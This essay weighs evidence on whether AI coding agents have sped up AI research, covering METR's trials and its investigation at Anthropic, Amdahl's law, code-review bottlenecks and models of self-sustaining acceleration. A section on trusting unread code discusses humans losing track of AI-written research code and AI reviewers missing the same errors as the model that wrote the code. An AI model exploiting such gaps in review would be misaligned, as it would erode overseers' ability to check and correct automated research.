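METR thinks the tools probably did speed developers up, and that the trial may have missed much of the effect because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes and doesn't help with the rest, so it saves 37.5% of her time. If she keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk having to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving at all. The more useful AI becomes, the fewer people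 will agree to work without it, so METR is changing the trial's design.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate for value was only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR asked. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that it slowed developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but METR itself doubts the size of the reported gains.

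### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a researcher's project takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of planning, meetings and interpreting results. If an agent cuts the coding to 5 hours, each project takes 25 hours instead of 40, so she finishes 1.6 projects in a 40-hour week instead of one.

The agent uses twice as many lines as she would have for the same job, bringing her weekly total to 3,200. While she is in meetings, it also builds small tools she would never have had time for, adding another 4,800 lines.

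| Measure | Change with the agent |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per week | 8 times as many |
| Speed of a coding task | 4 times as fast |
| Projects finished per week | 1.6 times as many |

All three figures are correct. If asked how much AI has helped her, she might well think of her coding and answer "four times". A trial that timed her coding tasks would also show a fourfold speedup. Her lab gets 1.6 times as many projects, plus the value of the tools.

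A trial can also underestimate the gain if it times one task at a time, because that leaves out the benefit of running several agents at once.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code raises a researcher's total output. If each line is as useful and concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled total output. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

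Such a number can come from a simple model in which research output is √(C × N), where C is the amount of coding done and N is the amount of everything else. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, C has risen only fourfold and output has doubled. In the example of the researcher and her agent, most of the extra code was padding or tools of little value, which is why an eightfold increase in code went with only 1.6 times as many projects.

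One reader of Kwa's note described a similar experience with products: faster coding lets them test more ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. Engineers probably also use much more code for each piece of research now. If each piece still needed the same amount of code and other work, and coding used to take half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time. Some of the extra code must be useful, but probably less so than the code they used to write by hand.

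The problem with self-estimates is that people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's first trial, tasks done with AI took about one and a half times as long as the developers believed. If Anthropic's researchers were equally wrong in March, the fourfold gain they estimated was about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, but the calculation gives an idea of how much such an error matters.

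### The public record of AI progress

None of these measures shows whether AI itself is improving faster. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, progress hardly sped up while agents were taking over most of the coding. The best score rose by about 14 or 15 points a year from 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

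Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, including this index, compared with a steady trend since 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, apparently caused it. They have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first came out in 2024, when AI wrote very little of the labs' code, so coding agents can't have started that acceleration.

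The steady trend since then seems to support Ruthenis, but AI could still have contributed a lot. If ideas keep getting harder to find, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, progress might have slowed by now without the agents. Crediting the agents could also be a mistake, because the labs' compute grew enormously and might have kept the trend going even if the agents had contributed nothing.

Any effect would also take time to appear. A researcher who works faster gets experimental results sooner, but the lab then has to use those results in a training run that may last three months, and test the model before releasing it. Agents did much less work in 2025 than in 2026, so released models may only now be starting to reflect what agents can do. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer for safety reasons, which had nothing to do with how productive its researchers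 were.

And the index may be a poor gauge of speed. It tracks the best model from any company, so one lab could accelerate without affecting the trend until it overtook the others. It is also unclear whether a rise from 150 to 160 takes the same amount of research as a rise from 140 to 150.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR provided better evidence in November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 staff members. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers this estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

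The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier ones because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. In September, the company had found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Zvi notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

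The unreleased models may also explain much of the difference from the public trend. A lab's internal models can be months ahead of anything outsiders can test, so an acceleration that began in 2026 would appear in them first. But these estimates rest on so few models that a single good one can change the trend, and they depend heavily on when the acceleration is assumed to have started. When Anthropic published its scores for Mythos Preview in April, progress appeared to have become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

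### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is also very unsure of this number. If Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would move about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. In that case, AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 rather than 2.

The most obvious alternative explanation is compute, which frontier companies have had more and more money to buy. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, but its published conclusion about the cause covers only training compute. Anthropic's total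 compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026, so extra experiments could still account for some of the change.

Hiring is a less likely explanation for the acceleration. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, but it had also roughly tripled in 2024, before the acceleration began.

If training compute grew at its usual rate, better methods and data must have contributed far more than before. The earlier estimates were 1.6 doublings a year from methods and 2.2 from compute, or 3.8 in total. To raise the total to 7.6 without faster growth in compute, methods would have to contribute 5.4 doublings a year, more than three times as many as before. This assumes that scores on the index rise in proportion to these doublings, and the estimates are for the whole field rather than for Anthropic.

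Anthropic's staff report even larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. That was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

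Even so, a twelvefold gain and a doubling of progress could both be roughly right. Greenblatt guessed that staff would need to work about five times faster to double progress, while Anthropic's estimate implied closer to forty times. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic probably underestimated how much its staff's extra productivity would matter.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access and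 free use of their models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI affects research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

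The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Labs can also train models most easily on these tasks, so the models may have improved less at everything else. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration. But METR may have underestimated the current pace if it gave too little weight to the effects of further automation.

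Two things make the result more credible. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations probably don't explain the result. And the lower end of the confidence interval for the benchmark trend is still 1.5, although that interval doesn't account for the possibility that the index itself is misleading.

If the central estimate is right, AI short of AGI has already given Anthropic most of the doubling that Ruthenis thought possible. METR was told that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. These gains are hard to reconcile with his claim that rich labs had already met any valuable need for engineering. They don't clearly refute it, though, because the agents also helped interpret results and choose the next experiment, and nobody has published separate figures for the gains from engineering.

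It also doesn't show whether a doubling is close to the limit. METR saw no evidence that a lack of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. But its assessment of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its latest view.

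## What slows research once code is cheap

METR estimates a doubling at Anthropic. How much more a lab could gain from faster engineering depends on how much of its work is not engineering, and on whether it can shrink that part too.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to that part's share of the running time. The same is true of a project. If coding takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

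1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. One participant in the thread with Ruthenis and Greenblatt imagined employees who spend half their time coding and half waiting for training runs. If their coding becomes ten times as fast, they get 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times, as much done. Even instant coding would only double their output.

| Share of time spent coding | Speed-up if coding is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if coding is instant |
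|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The formula assumes that everyone keeps working as before. Greenblatt replied that people who could code much faster would rearrange their work to wait less. Suppose a researcher's project takes 40 hours, 20 of coding and 20 of waiting. If her coding becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 22 hours. If she then spends two more hours on extra checks and smaller trial runs, and this cuts the waiting to 12 hours, the project takes 16 hours. She now works 2.5 times as fast as before, which is above the formula's limit of 2.

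The other participant agreed, and expected labs to shift compute towards their best researchers if AI tools helped those researchers get more out of it. That wouldn't require AGI, as long as less capable AI can handle most of the best researchers' daily work.

So the limit of 2 holds only if faster coding can't reduce the time spent on everything else. That depends on what the slow step is. Ruthenis had chips and research taste in mind, but there are other bottlenecks.

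### Reviewing the code

Software companies have already run into one of them, code review. Before new code joins a shared codebase, its author usually submits it as a pull request, a bundle of changes for a colleague to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged, and the company gave them AI tools without spending limits.

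By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but some of that rise had causes other than AI. He et al. prefer an estimate in which adopting AI raised output by 46%. It compares each developer's output before and after adoption and removes changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though they probably understate a benefit that grows with practice.

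The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. Review would have held everything up if its capacity had been fixed, but people reviewed more pull requests than before, and the company moved most of the extra reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

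Greenblatt's reply to Amdahl's law describes this fairly well, but the company's code may have become worse in ways that are hard to see. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't capture security holes, or code that works today and will be hard to change next year.

Elsewhere, review has caused more delay. In *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Hale (2026) describes a study by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton in which AI increased the amount of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but did not significantly increase completed software. Review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5.

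### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gains into later stages of software development. The study matched each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much output rose for developers who had adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

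| Output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues find that the pattern fits a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two inputs are equally important at the start and human effort stays fixed, the CES formula implies that unlimited AI output would raise the result of a stage by only 26%. Their own model has several stages, and agents help at more than one, so the total gain can be larger.

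The number of new apps has risen in the four app marketplaces studied, but people's total use of new apps has not.

Part of this loss wouldn't happen at a frontier lab. A lab doesn't have to find customers for its experimental code, and the study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which includes most research code. Many experiments need code to work only once, so careful review may not be worth the time. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. Labs write a lot of new code, so they may gain more from AI than the average software company.

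The shared training system is different because it has to work with everything else, and a mistake in it can waste weeks on thousands of chips. Labs also have their own steps after the code is finished, such as getting chip time, interpreting the results and fitting a change into the next model. We therefore can't use the drop from 2.8 to 1.3 to estimate how much research a lab gets from its extra code, but the drop is a good reason not to treat the amount of code as a measure of research.

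### Trusting work that nobody has read

The labs seem to be responding to the increase in code much as He and colleagues' company did. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now looks at every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

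Research code can also run without errors and still give the wrong answer about an idea. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 50 help. If the tests find all 50, but bugs and chance make 5% of the useless ideas look good too, the lab ends up with about 98 promising results, and nearly half of them are false. Ten times as many tests would produce ten times as many false leads, and someone has to check each one, often with a larger and more expensive experiment.

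Agents can do much of this checking, but a copy of the model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes. People may also get worse at checking as they do less of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learning a new programming library understood it less well when they used AI, and didn't get significantly more done on average.

Bodkin and colleagues want labs to deliberately slow down here. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would restore some of the human time that labs have been cutting, and a lab racing against others would have an obvious reason to resist.

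### Waiting, evaluation and data

Some delays would remain even if a lab had many more chips. A training run is a long series of updates to a model, and each update starts from the result of the one before. More chips let the lab use more data in each update, but beyond a certain point this hardly reduces the number of updates needed.

Research projects are often sequential in the same way. If each experiment in a series depends on the result of the last and takes ten days to run, a team can complete at most 36 a year, however fast it codes. With enough chips, it could pursue several such series at once, but no single series would go faster. To speed one up, the team would have to shorten the runs, and what it learned from them might not hold for longer ones.

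Evaluation, or finding out whether a new model is better, can be slow too. If a task takes an agent two days, testing a new model on it takes about two days, even if the lab tests a thousand copies at once. A higher score also doesn't always mean a more useful model. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers have to balance many. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful product, is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He doesn't say how he arrived at these figures, so they are best read as a practitioner's impression.

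It is less clear whether data will hold labs back. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Better filtering of web text probably gives a boost only once, but labs can keep making new exercises, with AI's help, for later stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research suggesting that most new methods work by getting more out of the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

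In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing because of safety and security concerns, even though they had the staff and chips to continue. Faster engineering could shorten such a pause by helping the labs build safeguards sooner, but it could also make the next one come earlier.

### Friction that grows with the number of agents

Lambert expects AI to take over most engineering and much routine research at the labs, but he doesn't expect progress to take off. He predicts "lossy self-improvement," in which models help build their successors but more of the effort is wasted as the lab adds agents and chips.

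His best example is the researcher who has to keep the agents busy. Going from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents is a big gain, and some people can use 30 or 40 productively. But very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day, and the agents are too similar to one another to come up with the rest. He concludes in Interconnects that the final limits will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Leaders will still have to decide who gets the chips, though he thinks this slows research relatively little.

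OpenAI's research staff averaged about three agent-workdays per human workday in the summer of 2026, so by Lambert's account the typical researcher there had not yet reached the hard part. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the creator of Claude Code has said that Anthropic is pushing towards a stage at which Claude itself starts most of the agents and hundreds or thousands of them run at once.

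If AI can assign sensible tasks, the supply of human ideas no longer limits how many agents a lab can use. Lambert thinks the models will soon run into the same problem. He doesn't measure how quickly the waste grows, and the evidence so far is mixed. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic suggests that friction hasn't cancelled the gains, but Lambert also predicted large gains at this stage, and his forecast about friction is for the period after the easy improvements.

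### A shrinking set of human tasks

Amdahl's law treats the share of work that AI can't do as fixed, but that share has been falling. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a lab in which AI can do a growing share α of research tasks and people do the rest. As AI takes over tasks, the people concentrate on those that remain. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can be at most

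(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people would produce alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, so that every project needs the same mix of tasks, this becomes 1/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's limit for instant coding. If researchers can partly make up for less of one task with more of another, the ceiling is much higher. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ is 0 | Ceiling if σ is 0.61 |
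|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | about 6 times |
| 75% | 4 times | about 35 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |

A lab gets near these ceilings only if it has an enormous amount of AI labour. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does per chip. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff only if both improve fast enough. If AI gets more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit how fast research moves. If it can do almost every task but does little work per chip, the lab has too little AI labour.

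Tadepalli estimates one return for capability and one for efficiency, both of which must be above 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are very uncertain, with 95% intervals that reach well below 1. In simulations that account for this uncertainty, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49% of the time, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of cases.

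On these numbers, the tasks that only people can do are disappearing quickly enough that they probably won't stop an acceleration. That would count against Ruthenis's view of senior researchers, but the evidence is indirect. Tadepalli infers the pace from the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests. Choosing a direction for next year's model isn't much like a long programming task, and people might still have to do it long after AI can complete tasks that take a month. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so 49% is not a forecast for a real lab.

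### Whether progress could feed itself

Cunningham and colleagues consider five possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, compute to run AI researchers, compute for training, and data. They ask whether AI progress could keep getting faster with no further growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a much stronger condition than a lab moving twice as fast while increasing all its inputs.

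Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress can accelerate itself by tracing the effects of a one-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time methods become about 2.7 times as efficient, so one point takes an improvement of roughly 15%. That improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the lab needs more research effort to keep up the same pace. Method efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that a 15% improvement in methods calls for 15% more effort. If the better AI supplies exactly that much extra effort, the pace holds steady. If it supplies more, progress accelerates by itself, and if it supplies less, progress slows unless the lab adds people or chips.

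One point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so by this test, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume no uplift at that point, because estimates of how much AI sped up engineering varied but were not conclusively above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and for the later uplift they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is well below 15%.

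The fourfold figure comes from staff using Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the calculation combines figures for two different models. Several other inputs affect the result more, as these variations show.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| Staff really became twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| Staff provide a third of research effort and chips the rest | 3% | 15% |
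| Research effort has grown fivefold a year, not threefold | 9% | 23% |
| Methods have improved tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% |

The third row is probably the most important correction. The survey asked about people's output, but research effort also includes experiments, which don't multiply when staff work faster. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point. So 9% is likely too high as an average for the period. The last row has the opposite effect. It uses the highest published estimate of how fast methods improve, and that number alone is enough to meet the condition.

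In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They don't think the evidence for any single bottleneck is overwhelming.

The gain per point has probably also been rising. Suppose staff became 1.5 times as productive over the first ten of those 16 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came with the last six. Then each of the first ten points added about 4%, and each of the last six added about 18%, which is above the threshold even though the average is still 9%. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in Anthropic's October polls fits such a rise, though those polls are weak evidence. To find out, a lab would have to keep its staff and chips the same and measure how much more research it gets done each time it switches to a better model.
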